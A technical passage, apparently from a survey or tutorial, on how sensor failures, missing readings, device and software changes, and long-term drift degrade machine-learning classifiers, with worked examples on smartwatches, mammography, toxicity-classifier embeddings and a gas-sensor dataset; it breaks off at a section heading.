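In the Gilbert–Elliott model, a burst is equally likely to end at any step, however long it has already lasted. The smartwatch data do not fit this model. Under it, heart-rate gaps with a median of 25 minutes would have a 90th percentile of about 83 minutes, and the longest of 162 gaps would last about 200 minutes. The actual figures were 155 and 1,492 minutes. A plausible reason is that brief losses of skin contact and days without the watch are different processes, which a single bad state cannot represent.

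*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026) uses four states instead of two and draws burst lengths from a heavy-tailed distribution called the Lomax distribution:

P(length > x) = (1 + x/s)^(−a)

Here s sets the scale and a sets how quickly long bursts become rare. Under the Gilbert–Elliott model, the chance that a burst exceeds twice a given length is the square of the chance that it exceeds that length, so very long bursts practically never happen. Under the Lomax distribution, doubling an already long length divides the chance of exceeding it by only about 2^a.

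Electrical interference may leave a reading in place but add a large error. Unlike an isolated spike, this impulsive noise is a recurring part of the signal. The usual description is Middleton's Class A model, which *Masked Symbol Modeling for Demodulation of Oversampled Baseband Communication Signals* (2025) gives as a mixture of bell curves. The number of impulses m that affect a reading follows a Poisson distribution with average A, and the noise then has variance

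σ_m² = σ_g² (1 + m / (AΓ))

where σ_g² is the variance of the background noise and Γ is the ratio of background to impulsive noise power. With A = 0.1 and Γ = 0.1, about 90% of readings contain only background noise, but a single impulse makes the standard deviation ten times as large. Errors of more than four overall standard deviations then affect 1.9% of readings. For a single bell curve with the same overall standard deviation, the figure is 0.006%. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise of the right average strength to test data would therefore miss nearly all the large errors.

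The Class A model treats successive readings as independent. *Statistical Characterization and Block-EM Estimation of Frequency-Domain NSI for OFDM Systems* (2026) describes the Markov–Middleton model, which adds bursts through a correlation parameter. This parameter is the probability that the noise stays in its current state from one reading to the next. Otherwise, the model draws the state again at random. If impulses are present 9% of the time, raising the parameter from 0 to 0.9 lengthens the average burst from 1.1 readings to 11.

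### Why averaging and voting do not remove bursts

Suppose interference adds 60 °C to 5% of the readings from a thermometer on a motor at 40 °C. An alarm that checks single readings against a limit of 80 °C will sound falsely on 5% of them. A common remedy is to check the median of the last nine readings instead, which exceeds 80 °C only if at least five of the nine readings do.

The median triggers a false alarm about 0.003% of the time when errors are independent, but 4.9% of the time when they come in bursts that last 20 readings on average. With such bursts, taking the median prevents almost no false alarms.

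Averaging has the same weakness. With these bursts, an average needs about 350 readings to be as steady as an average of ten readings with independent errors. At one reading per second, the alarm would take minutes to respond to real overheating. Even a very long average would remain 3 °C too high, because 5% of 60 is 3.

Sending data twice also helps less when losses come in bursts. In a simulation of cooperating robots, *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) tested a method that sends redundant copies of each message. At an 80% loss rate, the robots reached 21.9% of their waypoints when losses were independent and 17.5% when they came in bursts, which often destroyed both copies.

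The same reasoning applies across features. If three sensors each fail 5% of the time independently, all three are missing together about once in 8,000 readings. If the failures come from a shared battery or radio, all three are missing 5% of the time. The smartwatch in Goodman and colleagues' study produced nine features from two sensors. Whenever the heart rate was missing, so was the interval between beats, and when the accelerometer's data were missing, almost all the other features were too. A classifier with nine features may therefore have only two independent sources of evidence, and a vote among the features would count the same failure several times.

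### Classifiers that lose sensor channels

In *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition*, Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026) trained classifiers to recognise activities and then removed part of their input at test time. Their largest sensor network, in the Opportunity dataset, has 113 channels from 19 sensor units on the body. They removed 30% of the input as scattered points, blocks of time, single measurement axes, types of sensor (such as the gyroscopes at some positions) or whole units. They chose what to remove at random rather than to cause the most harm.

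The scores below are macro-F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections and weights every activity equally, with a maximum of 100. Training for all the classifiers included simulated failures. BRITS is a neural network that fills in missing values before the data go to a separate classifier. MCSTN, the researchers' own classifier, works directly on data with missing values.

| Method | Complete data | Points | Time blocks | Axes | Sensor types | Whole units |
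|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.5 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 79.9 |
| BRITS and classifier | 90.2 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 86.0 |
| MCSTN | 93.7 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 90.3 |

Removing scattered points did the least harm to every method, so a robustness test that removes only random points is too easy. Removing blocks of time did not do much more harm, probably because other sensors could often make up for the missing readings. On PAMAP2, a dataset with three sensor units, the losses were much smaller, but the test data came from only one person.

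A missing sensor does far more damage when it is the main source of information about the label. In *LSM-2*, Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2025) trained a model on day-long wearable records, all incomplete, with 49% of the data missing on average. The model's F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) for distinguishing 20 activities fell from 0.47 to 0.20 without the accelerometer features. Removing the optical pulse sensor lowered its score for detecting high blood pressure only from 0.65 to 0.61.

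### Filling in gaps or training with them

Filling in a missing value gives the classifier a complete input but hides how uncertain the value is. Suppose that motor temperatures follow a bell curve with an average of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C, and that a motor is overheated above 80 °C. If a reading is missing and software fills in 60 °C, the classifier labels the motor as not overheated, although there is a 2.3% chance that it is. A classifier trained on examples with the reading removed can learn this probability directly.

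Filling in missing readings works best for short gaps in slowly changing quantities. *Presenting DiaData for Research on Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) recommends it for brief gaps in glucose readings but suggests discarding gaps of four hours or more. How well it works also depends on what the classifier predicts. In *Activity and Subject Detection for UCI HAR Dataset* (2025), filling in simulated gaps in phone recordings gave 88.6–93.6% accuracy for recognising activities, compared with 93.9% on complete data. Accuracy for recognising which person carried the phone was 73.4–75.9%, compared with 80.2% on complete data.

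Filling in a missing reading fails when the features that best predict it disappear at the same time. In Goodman and colleagues' data, heart rate and the interval between beats predict each other almost perfectly, but they come from the same sensor. Standard tests remove one value at random and leave the other in place, so they greatly overstate how well the method would work in a real outage. When Goodman and colleagues trained BRITS on gaps copied from real outages, its error on long gaps fell by 43%.

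Fan and colleagues' results do not support a simple ranking of the two approaches. Training on simulated failures raised the average score under failures for every method tested, by 0.95 points for BRITS and up to 4.64 points for a classifier that does not fill in missing values. It also raised MCSTN's score on complete data. When data were missing, MCSTN lost 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.3 for BRITS and 6.5 for SAITS, another method of filling in missing values. This comparison is uneven because MCSTN already scored higher on complete data.

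Xu and colleagues' comparison gives clearer support for learning from gaps in the data rather than filling them in. An earlier model, trained on filled-in data, matched theirs on ordinary activity records. Without accelerometer data, the earlier model scored 0.14 and theirs scored 0.20. The models also differed in other ways, so the filling-in may not explain all of this difference.

Training with removed channels cannot replace information that no other sensor has, as the accelerometer test shows. The simulated failures also have to resemble the real ones. Fan and colleagues tested the same five types of failure they had used in training, and did not test drift, clipping or calibration errors.

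The classifier also needs a record of which readings are missing. After the usual rescaling of features, zero means an average reading, so a zero in place of a missing value looks like real data. When Fan and colleagues ran MCSTN without marking which values were missing, its score with missing sensor types fell from 91.6 to 83.2. Some devices create the same problem by recording missing values as zero. *OpenMHC* (2026) recodes heart rates of zero and whole days with no steps as missing.

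### When a missing reading carries information

Whether a reading is missing can depend on the label. Let M = 1 mean that the reading is missing. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | M = 1) = P(M = 1 | Y) P(Y) / P(M = 1)

A missing reading is evidence about the label unless readings are equally likely to go missing in every class. Suppose heat loosens the thermometer's connector, so that 40% of readings from overheated motors are missing but only 4% from the others. If 2.3% of motors are overheated, a missing reading raises the probability that a motor is overheated to 19%. Software that fills in 60 °C without recording that it did so discards this evidence.

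Missing values in medical records often form informative patterns, since a doctor's decision to order a test gives information about the patient. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) cites several studies in which using the pattern of missing values improved predictions, including work on intensive-care data.

Some sensors transmit only when something happens, such as a door opening. *LoRIS* (Pandey, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 850 sensors in hotels, some of which work this way. If a door sensor sends nothing, the door has normally not moved, but the cause could also be a flat battery or a lost packet. Regular status messages would distinguish a working sensor from one that has failed, although a single lost packet could still hide an event.

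Training only on fairly complete records can also bias a classifier. *Towards Objective Estimation of Physical Functioning Status in Breast-Cancer Patients* (2026) required at least one complete week of smartwatch data around each clinic visit. The paper acknowledges that patients with more complete data may differ systematically from the rest. If the sickest patients wear the watch least, the classifier learns mostly from healthier ones.

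Evidence from missing readings can also easily lose its value. If an engineer fits a better connector that fails equally often at any temperature, the probability of overheating given a missing reading returns to 2.3%, but a frozen classifier would still use 19%. This is concept shift, even though neither the motors nor the accuracy of the readings that arrive has changed.

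## Identifying changes of device, user, surroundings and software

Improvements other than a better connector can also disrupt a classifier. When a user buys a new phone, a hospital replaces a scanner, or an update changes the numbers a device reports, the classifier's inputs change even though every sensor works as its maker intended. Inputs also change with the season and with the people who wear the sensors.

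The table gives the usual effects. The last column matters because an operator who knows the date of a change can take readings before and after it, or delay it until the classifier has passed a new test.

| Change | Inputs, P(X) | Classes, P(Y) | Label given the input | Onset | Date known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New unit or model of device | Change | Same | Usually changes | Sudden for each device, gradual across many | Yes if the operator replaces it, no if the user does |
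| Different way of wearing or carrying it | Change | Same | Usually changes | Sudden, often brief | No |
| Season and weather | Change | Often change | Changes unless the features determine the label | Gradual and recurring for seasons, faster for weather | Seasons yes, weather a few days ahead |
| Different people | Change | Often change | Often changes | Gradual, or sudden at a new site | Only if planned |
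| New units or encoding | Change | Same | Changes | Sudden | Yes, for whoever makes the change |
| Firmware or imaging software | Change | Same | Usually changes | Sudden for each device | Only if the maker announces it |
| New upstream model | Change | Same | Changes | Sudden | Yes, if the operator controls or can see the version |

### Differences between devices

White, Finnegan and colleagues (2024) mounted ten units of each of four wearable devices on a shaker table that moved them all in the same way (*Comparison of raw accelerometry data from ActiGraph, Apple Watch, Garmin, and Fitbit*). They scored how well units of the same model agreed, on a scale where 1 means that none of the variation in the readings came from differences between units or random errors. The score was 0.99 for Apple watches, 0.97 for ActiGraph research devices and 0.88 for both Garmin and Fitbit watches.

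The device models also differed. On average, the Apple watches read 0.021 gravities lower than the ActiGraphs at the same speeds (one gravity is the acceleration of a falling object). This comparison does not use the table's true acceleration, so it is unaffected by a discrepancy in the paper, whose reference values are only about a third of what its own formula gives.

Differences between device models can grow with the strength of the movement. In *A Case-Study on Variations Observed in Accelerometers Across Devices*, Alvarado, Quadri and colleagues (2022) strapped a research sensor and two phones, with limits of 16, 8 and 2 g, to the same leg of each of four people. The devices' readings moved further apart as the activity became more vigorous, while two research sensors of the same model differed by a small, steady amount. The phone with the 2 g limit clips the peaks of hard movements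 because of its specified range, not because of a fault.

Devices also take readings at different rates. *HALO* (2026) found rates of 20 to 100 readings per second across activity-recognition datasets. A classifier that takes 200 readings at a time would receive two seconds of movement from the fastest device and ten seconds from the slowest, so the same walk would seem five times as fast on the slowest device. Resampling the slower signal can correct the speed but cannot restore vibrations above 10 cycles per second. On the phones Alvarado and colleagues studied, the operating system set the rate, so a software update alone could change it.

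*Smart Devices are Different* (2015) tested 36 phones and watches of 13 models and found that differences between them significantly impaired activity recognition. *Enhancing Causal Estimation through Unlabeled Offline Data* (2022) explains that nine people carried the phones in a tight pouch around the waist, so differences between the phones' readings came from the devices and not from the movement.

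A real change of device usually brings other changes with it. In *HeteroWear* (2026), a baseline classifier trained on phones had a macro-F1 score of only 49.1 out of 100 on watches, and one trained on watches scored 53.8 on phones. A training method designed for mixed devices raised these scores to 55.6 and 59.1. However, this test changes body position as well as device, because people wear watches on the wrist and usually carry phones elsewhere. The survey *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (2025) treats these two changes as separate problems.

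### People and how they carry their devices

Changing only where a phone is carried can have little effect on a classifier's accuracy. The classifier in *Human Activity Recognition from Smartphone Sensor Data for Clinical Trials* (2025) was 94.5% accurate with the phone in the hand, 94.8% in a handbag and up to 97.4% in other places. The paper presents it as working across positions, and a classifier trained on a single position could lose much more accuracy.

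A change of population can have a far larger effect. In *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults*, Khayami, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained six neural networks on watch data from students and tested them, without retraining, on younger adults and on a group with an average age of 71. One network's F1 score for recognising walking was 94% for the younger adults and 45% for the older ones. The six networks' average scores across all activities ranged from 38.4% to 60.5% on the older group.

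Age does not explain the whole gap. When Khayami and colleagues trained and tested the networks within each group, the scores were still 75.8–81.5% for the younger adults and 34.4–57.1% for the older ones, so the older group's data were harder to classify even for networks trained on other older people. The younger adults performed set activities under supervision, whereas the older ones went about their normal lives and spent 87% of the recorded time sitting or standing. The researchers also labelled the two datasets differently. One 62-year-old took part in the supervised recordings, and the networks scored about 21 points higher on this person than on the older group, but lower than on the younger adults. This suggests that both age and the recording conditions matter, though data from one person are not enough to show how much each contributes.

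### Scanners in breast screening

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) on 115,973 women in five British screening services. The system flagged for further tests 6.3% of women scanned on an older machine, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer one by the same maker. The scanners were used on different women, which may explain part of the gap.

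The researchers then ran the system at two London services in late 2023 with thresholds based on data from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than one without, was still 0.98, the same as on the older data. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so the system still ranked cases well, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores. A new threshold lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%. Kelly and colleagues name newer scanners, a different mix of cases and changes in the human readers' behaviour as sources of drift. Of these, only the installation of a scanner has a date that the hospital knows in advance.

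Features computed from images can also depend on the scanner. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examined blood-cell classifiers that used such features. Removing the three combinations of features that differed most between scanners raised macro-F1 on unfamiliar scanners by 6.3 points, with no loss on the original data. The classifiers had apparently relied partly on properties of the scanner.

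### Season and weather

Whether a change of season harms a classifier depends on what the label means. Suppose the average temperature of the motors from the earlier examples rises from 60 to 65 °C in summer, with a standard deviation of 10 °C. The share of readings above 80 °C then rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. Both P(X) and P(Y) have changed, but a reading of 82 °C still means an overheated motor, so this is covariate shift and the alarm needs no adjustment.

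Now suppose the label is "worn bearing". In winter, healthy motors average 60 °C and worn ones 75 °C, each group has a standard deviation of 5 °C, and 10% of the motors are worn. A motor at 70 °C then has a 33% chance of being worn. In summer, when both averages are 5 °C higher, a motor at 70 °C has only a 2% chance. P(Y) is the same as in winter, but P(Y|X) has changed. Adding room temperature as a feature would solve the problem if the training data covered both seasons.

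One year of training data may not be enough, because data also differ from year to year. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (Yang and Feng, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a map of tree species fitted to one year of satellite data was less accurate in another year.

### Changes made by software

If an update makes a thermometer report in Fahrenheit, a motor at 40 °C reads 104, and an alarm set at 80 sounds for every motor above 26.7 °C. As with the 3-degree offset, P(Y|X) changes but the readings lose no information, so converting them back restores the classifier completely. The same is true if an update swaps the codes for two types of machine.

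Some changes to preprocessing cannot be reversed. Khayami and colleagues left gravity in their accelerometer signals, so a still watch reads 1 g, divided among its three axes according to its orientation. If an update removed gravity, a still watch would read 0 on every axis. The classifier would lose the orientation, which can help it tell lying from standing, and nobody could recover it from those readings.

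White and colleagues warn that makers of wearables can update the algorithms behind their activity estimates at any time without users' knowledge. The same watch on the same wrist could then report a different amount of activity.

*The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a software update to an ultrasound machine. The machine estimates the stiffness of a breast mass from the speed of a wave passing through it. For the same masses in 385 patients, the average measured speed was 2.95 metres per second with the old software and 4.80 with the new.

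The researchers had trained their classifiers on 1,288 other patients, using the old software. With the new software, the AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for a form of logistic regression and from 0.872 to 0.934 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a third method, MARS. The new software displays very stiff masses better, which may explain the two improvements. But the AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks cases. Because speeds were 63% higher on average, using a threshold chosen for the old readings could lead to many more women having biopsies even if the AUC improved.

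Software updates are easy to confuse with other changes over time. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) found many software versions within one mammography dataset and noted that versions may correlate with time. An operator can separate the effects of an update from other changes by recording the version with each reading, provided the machines are updated on different dates. An update makes each machine's readings jump on the date that machine was updated, while a change in the patients would not follow those dates.

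### Replacing an upstream model

When a classifier takes features from another model, even an improvement to that model can cause drift. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on the same 117,709 examinations. The AUC for cancers found at screening rose from 0.949 to 0.976, and the number of examinations with a score of 2 rose from 5,930 to 10,684. The rate of cancer found at screening was similar in both versions for a score of 10 (5.4% and 5.5%), but fell from 3.4 to 2.4 per thousand for a score of 9. For a classifier that used these scores as a feature, both P(X) and P(Y|X) would change, although the images were identical.

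The disruption is much greater when the features are embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise its input. Each number has meaning only within one version of the network. Yang and Feng studied TESSERA, which summarises a year of satellite data for each 10-metre square of land as 128 numbers. They trained a classifier on version 2 embeddings to recognise four types of land cover, then gave it version 1.1 embeddings of the same places. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 6.1%, far worse than random guessing. The software gave no warning because both versions use 128 numbers.

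Yang and Feng then trained a small neural network to convert version 1.1 embeddings into version 2, using 3,835 locations that had both. This restored accuracy to 91.7%. At a separate set of sites, accuracy with the same converter was only 59.7%, compared with 77.0% for real version 2 embeddings. A converter trained on data from those sites raised accuracy to 78.4%, even though its output was less similar to the real embeddings, so measuring similarity is a poor substitute for testing the classifier.

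These were real releases, but the test gave older embeddings to a newer classifier, whereas in an upgrade an older classifier receives newer embeddings. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes the upgrade case. Moving every dependent model to new embeddings often took months or even quarters, so the developers used a linear formula to convert the new embeddings back to the old format. They found no loss of performance in their tests.

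### Safety classifiers under simulated embedding drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST*, asked whether classifiers that detect toxic text still work after updates to the language model that supplies their features. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and used two Qwen language models to compute embeddings of 896 or 1,024 numbers, each scaled to length 1. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the comments and tested it on 20%, where it reached an AUC of 0.85–0.90.

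They then froze the classifier and altered the test embeddings by adding independent random noise to every number, applying the same shift to every comment, or rotating the embeddings. The drift was simulated, with no real model update. The paper acknowledges that real updates may behave differently and that the size of drift in practice is unknown.

At a drift magnitude σ below 0.01, the AUC fell by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028, it was 0.4975, no better than chance. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors were high-confidence predictions. An operator who monitored only confidence could easily miss this failure.

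The paper tries to explain the collapse with a signal-to-noise ratio. The classifier computes a score w·z + b from an embedding z and uses its sign to choose the label. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each number adds an error to the score with variance ‖w‖²σ². The paper assumes a typical score of 1 and sets ‖w‖² equal to the number of dimensions, d = 896. For σ = 0.02, this gives

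SNR = 1 / (dσ²) = 1 / (896 × 0.0004) ≈ 2.79

The paper's arithmetic is correct, but it does not support the conclusion that classification degrades to chance when this ratio is below about 3. At a ratio of 2.79, the score is √2.79 ≈ 1.67 standard deviations from zero, so the noise reverses its sign only about 5% of the time. A classifier that was right 80% of the time would still be right 77%. On the same assumptions, σ would have to reach about 0.27 to reverse 45% of the labels.

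The paper also understates the size of the noise. It equates σ = 0.02 with a turn of about 1° in the embedding, which is right for the shared shift because that has length σ. But independent noise in 896 numbers has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which turns the embedding by about 31°.

The collapse under independent noise could still be real. The classifier divides each number by its standard deviation in the training data. If the embeddings lie close together, these standard deviations are small and the division magnifies the noise, which the derivation doesn't account for. The result for the shared shift is harder to explain. The paper reports an AUC of roughly 0.46–0.52 for all three kinds of drift at their greatest magnitude, but adding the same vector to every embedding changes all the scores by nearly the same amount, so their order, and therefore the AUC, should barely change.

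Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But their tuned model had 4 billion parameters and their untuned one 0.6 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result.

Random noise is a poor substitute for a new upstream model when testing a repair, because noise destroys information that no converter can restore. Yang and Feng's converter recovered most of the lost accuracy because the older embeddings still contained nearly all the information the classifier needed, in a different form.

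## Estimating drift from past records

Simulating drift or correcting for it first requires measuring how real readings have changed. One widely used record is the gas-sensor dataset from *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (Vergara, Vembu and colleagues, 2012). Its ten chronological batches cover three years of readings from the same 16 sensors, so replacing devices explains none of the change.

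### Three years of gas readings

Each sensor contains a heated metal-oxide film whose resistance changes when gas molecules stick to it. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes how a computer-controlled system sent clean dry air through the sensor chamber for 50 seconds, then air containing one of six gases for 100 seconds, then clean air for 200 seconds. The gases came in random order, unlike those in a separate wind-tunnel dataset, where the time of a recording can reveal which gas was present.

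Each sensor supplies eight features, for 128 in total. One is the largest change in resistance from the clean-air level, and another is that change divided by the resistance in the gas. The other six describe how the resistance rises and falls as the gas arrives and leaves.

The table below combines batch sizes from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013) with test results that Seiter, Fries and colleagues report in *Anchor PCA* (2026). They trained a logistic regression on batches 1–6 and tested it on batches 7–10.

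| Batch | Months | Measurements | Of which toluene | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 445 | 74 | Training |
| 2 | 3, 4, 8–10 | 1,244 | 5 | Training |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 0 | Training |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 0 | Training |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 0 | Training |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 467 | Training |
| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 568 | 86.1 |
| 8 | 22–23 | 294 | 18 | 85.4 |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 470 | 101 | 64.5 |
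| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 600 | 64.2 |

Accuracy stayed near 86% for three months after the training data ended, then fell to 64%. The dataset has no measurements from months 25–29 or 31–35. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* mentions a five-month gap intended to contaminate the sensors, so the late drift may be more severe than ordinary use would cause.

Vergara and colleagues had already found that drift made classifiers worse over the three years. They proposed a weighted combination of classifiers trained at different times, which did better than the methods they compared it with. The *AutoML* paper later trained a range of classifiers on batches 1–5 and tested them on batches 6–10. A support vector machine's F1 score was 0.98 when training and test data were both drawn at random from all ten batches, but 0.43 when it was tested on the later batches. The weighted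 combination's score fell from 0.98 to 0.29. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, 2026) lists the combination among methods that use labelled data collected during operation. The later test supplied no such data, so it does not refute the original result.

A fall in accuracy shows that drift affects a particular classifier, but it does not measure the drift. Seiter and colleagues tested seven classifiers on the same readings. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 70% to 90% on batch 8 and from 64% to 83% on batch 9. Some classifiers lost accuracy between those two batches, and others gained it.

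### Sensor ageing or different gases?

The sensors aged over the three years, but the mix of gases they measured also changed. Toluene makes up 17% of batch 1, less than 1% of batch 2, none of batches 3–5 and 20% of batch 6. In the *AutoML* test, toluene accounted for only 79 of the 3,633 training measurements, compared with 1,754 of the 10,277 test measurements. All 79 came from the first ten months. Some of the fall in F1 may therefore come from label shift and a shortage of toluene examples.

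The shortage cannot explain all of it. Landers left toluene out and trained neural networks on batches 1–2. One version was chosen partly because it averaged at least 90% accuracy across the other five gases on batches 3–5, but it averaged 60% on batches 6–10.

Concentration causes a subtler problem. Suppose that a sensor's response is proportional to ln(1 + C), where C is the concentration in parts per million. Doubling C from 100 to 200 raises the response by 15%. If the sensor has meanwhile lost 13% of its sensitivity, the two changes cancel:

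0.87 × ln(201) ≈ ln(101)

The average reading is the same in both periods, so comparing averages would not reveal any drift. Conversely, a change in concentration alone would look like sensor drift, just as cooler motors can look like a gain error. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about the true quantity Z.

### Reference samples and reference instruments

The most direct solution is to keep Z fixed. If an engineer measures the same sample every month, any lasting change in the average reading comes from the sensor or its surroundings. The gas experiment did this by measuring clean air before every exposure. The main feature in its data is the change in resistance from the clean-air level, so a constant offset cancels out.

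Clean air contains none of the target gases, so readings taken in it cannot show whether a sensor has become less sensitive to them. Detecting that loss requires a reference gas, preferably at several concentrations, and the sensors' response to it must drift in the same way as their response to the target gases. The dataset's many repeated exposures to the same gas at the same concentration can serve this purpose. In the field, someone has to bring the reference gas to the sensor. Dong and colleagues note that calibration with labelled data reliably restores performance but is often impractical during real use.

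When nobody can control Z, the quantity a sensor measures, a more accurate instrument beside the sensor can record it. The Air Quality dataset, which Landers also used, contains hourly readings from five gas sensors in an Italian city, along with carbon monoxide concentrations from a reference instrument. With such data, an analyst can fit the sensor equation x = b + g·z + e separately for each month and check whether the offset b or the gain g has changed.

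Gaps in the reference and sensor records limit this method. After removing incomplete rows, Landers had 1,573 hours from the first 12 weeks, or 78% of the total. The reference also measures only some of what affects the sensors, so crosstalk from an unrecorded pollutant can look like ageing.

### How long to average: Allan variance

Averaging repeated readings of a reference sample reduces noise, but the sensor may drift during the readings. Allan variance shows when further averaging stops helping.

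To calculate it, divide a long run of readings into consecutive blocks of m readings and average each block. If A_k is the average of block k, then

Allan variance = ½ × average of (A_{k+1} − A_k)²

The factor of ½ makes the result equal the ordinary variance when m = 1 and the readings contain only independent noise. The square root is called the Allan deviation.

Suppose that two thermometers each take eight readings of a motor held at 60 °C:

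Thermometer 1: 59, 61, 61, 59, 61, 59, 59, 61

Thermometer 2: 59, 59, 59, 59, 61, 61, 61, 61

Both thermometers gave the same readings in a different order, so both sets have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 1. For single readings, the Allan variance is 1.43 for the first thermometer and 0.29 for the second. When the readings are averaged in blocks of four, the first thermometer's errors cancel, so its averages are 60 and 60 and its Allan variance is 0. The second thermometer's errors don't cancel, so its averages are 59 and 61 and its Allan variance is 2.

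A real sensor usually has both kinds of error. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ and that the offset also takes a random step, with variance q, between one reading and the next. This slow wandering is called a random walk. The Allan variance is then

σ²/m + q(2m² + 1)/(6m)

The first term shrinks as the blocks get longer, while the second grows roughly as qm/3. The table uses σ = 1 °C and steps with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C, so q = 0.0025.

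| Readings per block | Part from noise | Part from wandering | Allan deviation (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.008 | 0.33 |
| 35 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.833 | 0.91 |

The best block length for averaging is about σ√(3/q), or 35 readings, which takes about 35 minutes at one reading a minute. Averages over 1,000 minutes differ from one another almost as much as single readings do.

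The true quantity has to stay constant throughout the run, because otherwise its changes count as wandering. The run also has to be much longer than the blocks. A record of 10,000 readings contains only nine differences between successive blocks of 1,000, so the last row of such a table would be very uncertain.

The gas dataset is unsuitable for this calculation. The gas and concentration vary between measurements, and *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* notes that measurements within a batch are not in chronological order. The clean-air periods last at most 200 seconds each, which is too short to show drift over months.

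### Regression on known exposures

When the true quantity varies but someone has recorded it, regression can remove its effect. In the gas dataset, the analyst fits a curve for each gas to predict a feature from its concentration, then checks whether the difference between the actual and predicted values changes over time.

The *e-spacings* paper uses this method to test for drift. It reduces the 128 features to eight principal components, the combinations of features that vary most across the early readings. It fits the curves to half the measurements from batches 1–3 and uses another quarter to measure the normal size of the prediction errors. It then tests up to three measurements of each gas from each later batch, 120 in all.

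In the main run, the test detected a change at the 17th measurement, in batch 5. It raised no alarm on a control set from the early batches. But the result depends on which measurements are randomly selected. The two main versions of the test detected drift in 91% and 94% of 1,000 repetitions. They took an average of 69 and 65 measurements, reaching batches 8 and 7, with each failure counted as 120 measurements. Detection in batch 5 was therefore unusually early. The test treats any drift within the 13 months of reference data as normal.

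Drift can distort a regression's estimate of how concentration affects sensor response. If later batches used higher concentrations while the sensors were losing sensitivity, a single curve fitted to all the batches would be too flat. Adding a separate constant for each batch reduces this problem, as long as every batch covers a range of concentrations. If a gas is missing from a batch, as toluene is from batches 3–5, no regression can show how the sensors would have responded to it then.

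The recorded exposures must also be correct. Fonollosa and colleagues report that, because of experimental errors, a few measurements, mainly in batch 7, were made at lower concentrations than planned. If a record gave the planned concentration instead of the actual one, the regression would wrongly indicate a loss of sensitivity.

### Finding the drift directions

A drift direction is a combination of features along which the readings move together over time. Landers estimated such directions from batches 1–5. The first step is to remove the known response to gas and concentration. For measurement i of gas g, feature j is

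x_ij = a_jg + b_jg·L_i + c_jg·L_i² + r_ij

where L_i is the logarithm of the concentration. Regression estimates a, b and c for each feature and gas, and the residual r_ij is the part they do not explain.

The next step is to average the residuals within each batch. This gives a list of 128 averages, m_k, for batch k. Subtracting each list from the next gives the movement between batches:

d_k = m_{k+1} − m_k

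Five batches give four of these differences, which form the rows of a matrix D with 128 columns. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into three:

D = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V, called singular vectors, are the drift directions. They are perpendicular to one another, and the singular values in S measure the total movement along each. The first direction accounts for the most squared movement.

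For example, with two features, three differences might be (0.3, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.04, −0.03). The first two point in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and have lengths 0.5 and 1. The third is perpendicular to them and has length 0.05. The singular values are therefore √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12 and 0.05, and the first direction accounts for 99.8% of the squared movement.

Landers kept all four directions. The method cannot find more directions than there are differences between batches, so the drift may have more than four. A classifier trained to be less sensitive to these four directions did better on batches 6–10 than classifiers trained with any of ten random sets of four directions, so the directions carry some information about later drift.

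Some batch averages are less reliable than others. Batches 4 and 5 have fewer than 200 measurements each, compared with 1,586 in batch 3, but D weights each difference equally. The regression also doesn't fully remove the influence of concentration. A 10% loss of sensitivity changes a strong response more than a weak one, so the average residual still depends on which concentrations a batch contains. Landers acknowledges that remaining differences in concentration may contribute to the measured changes in performance.

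### What a few directions mean physically

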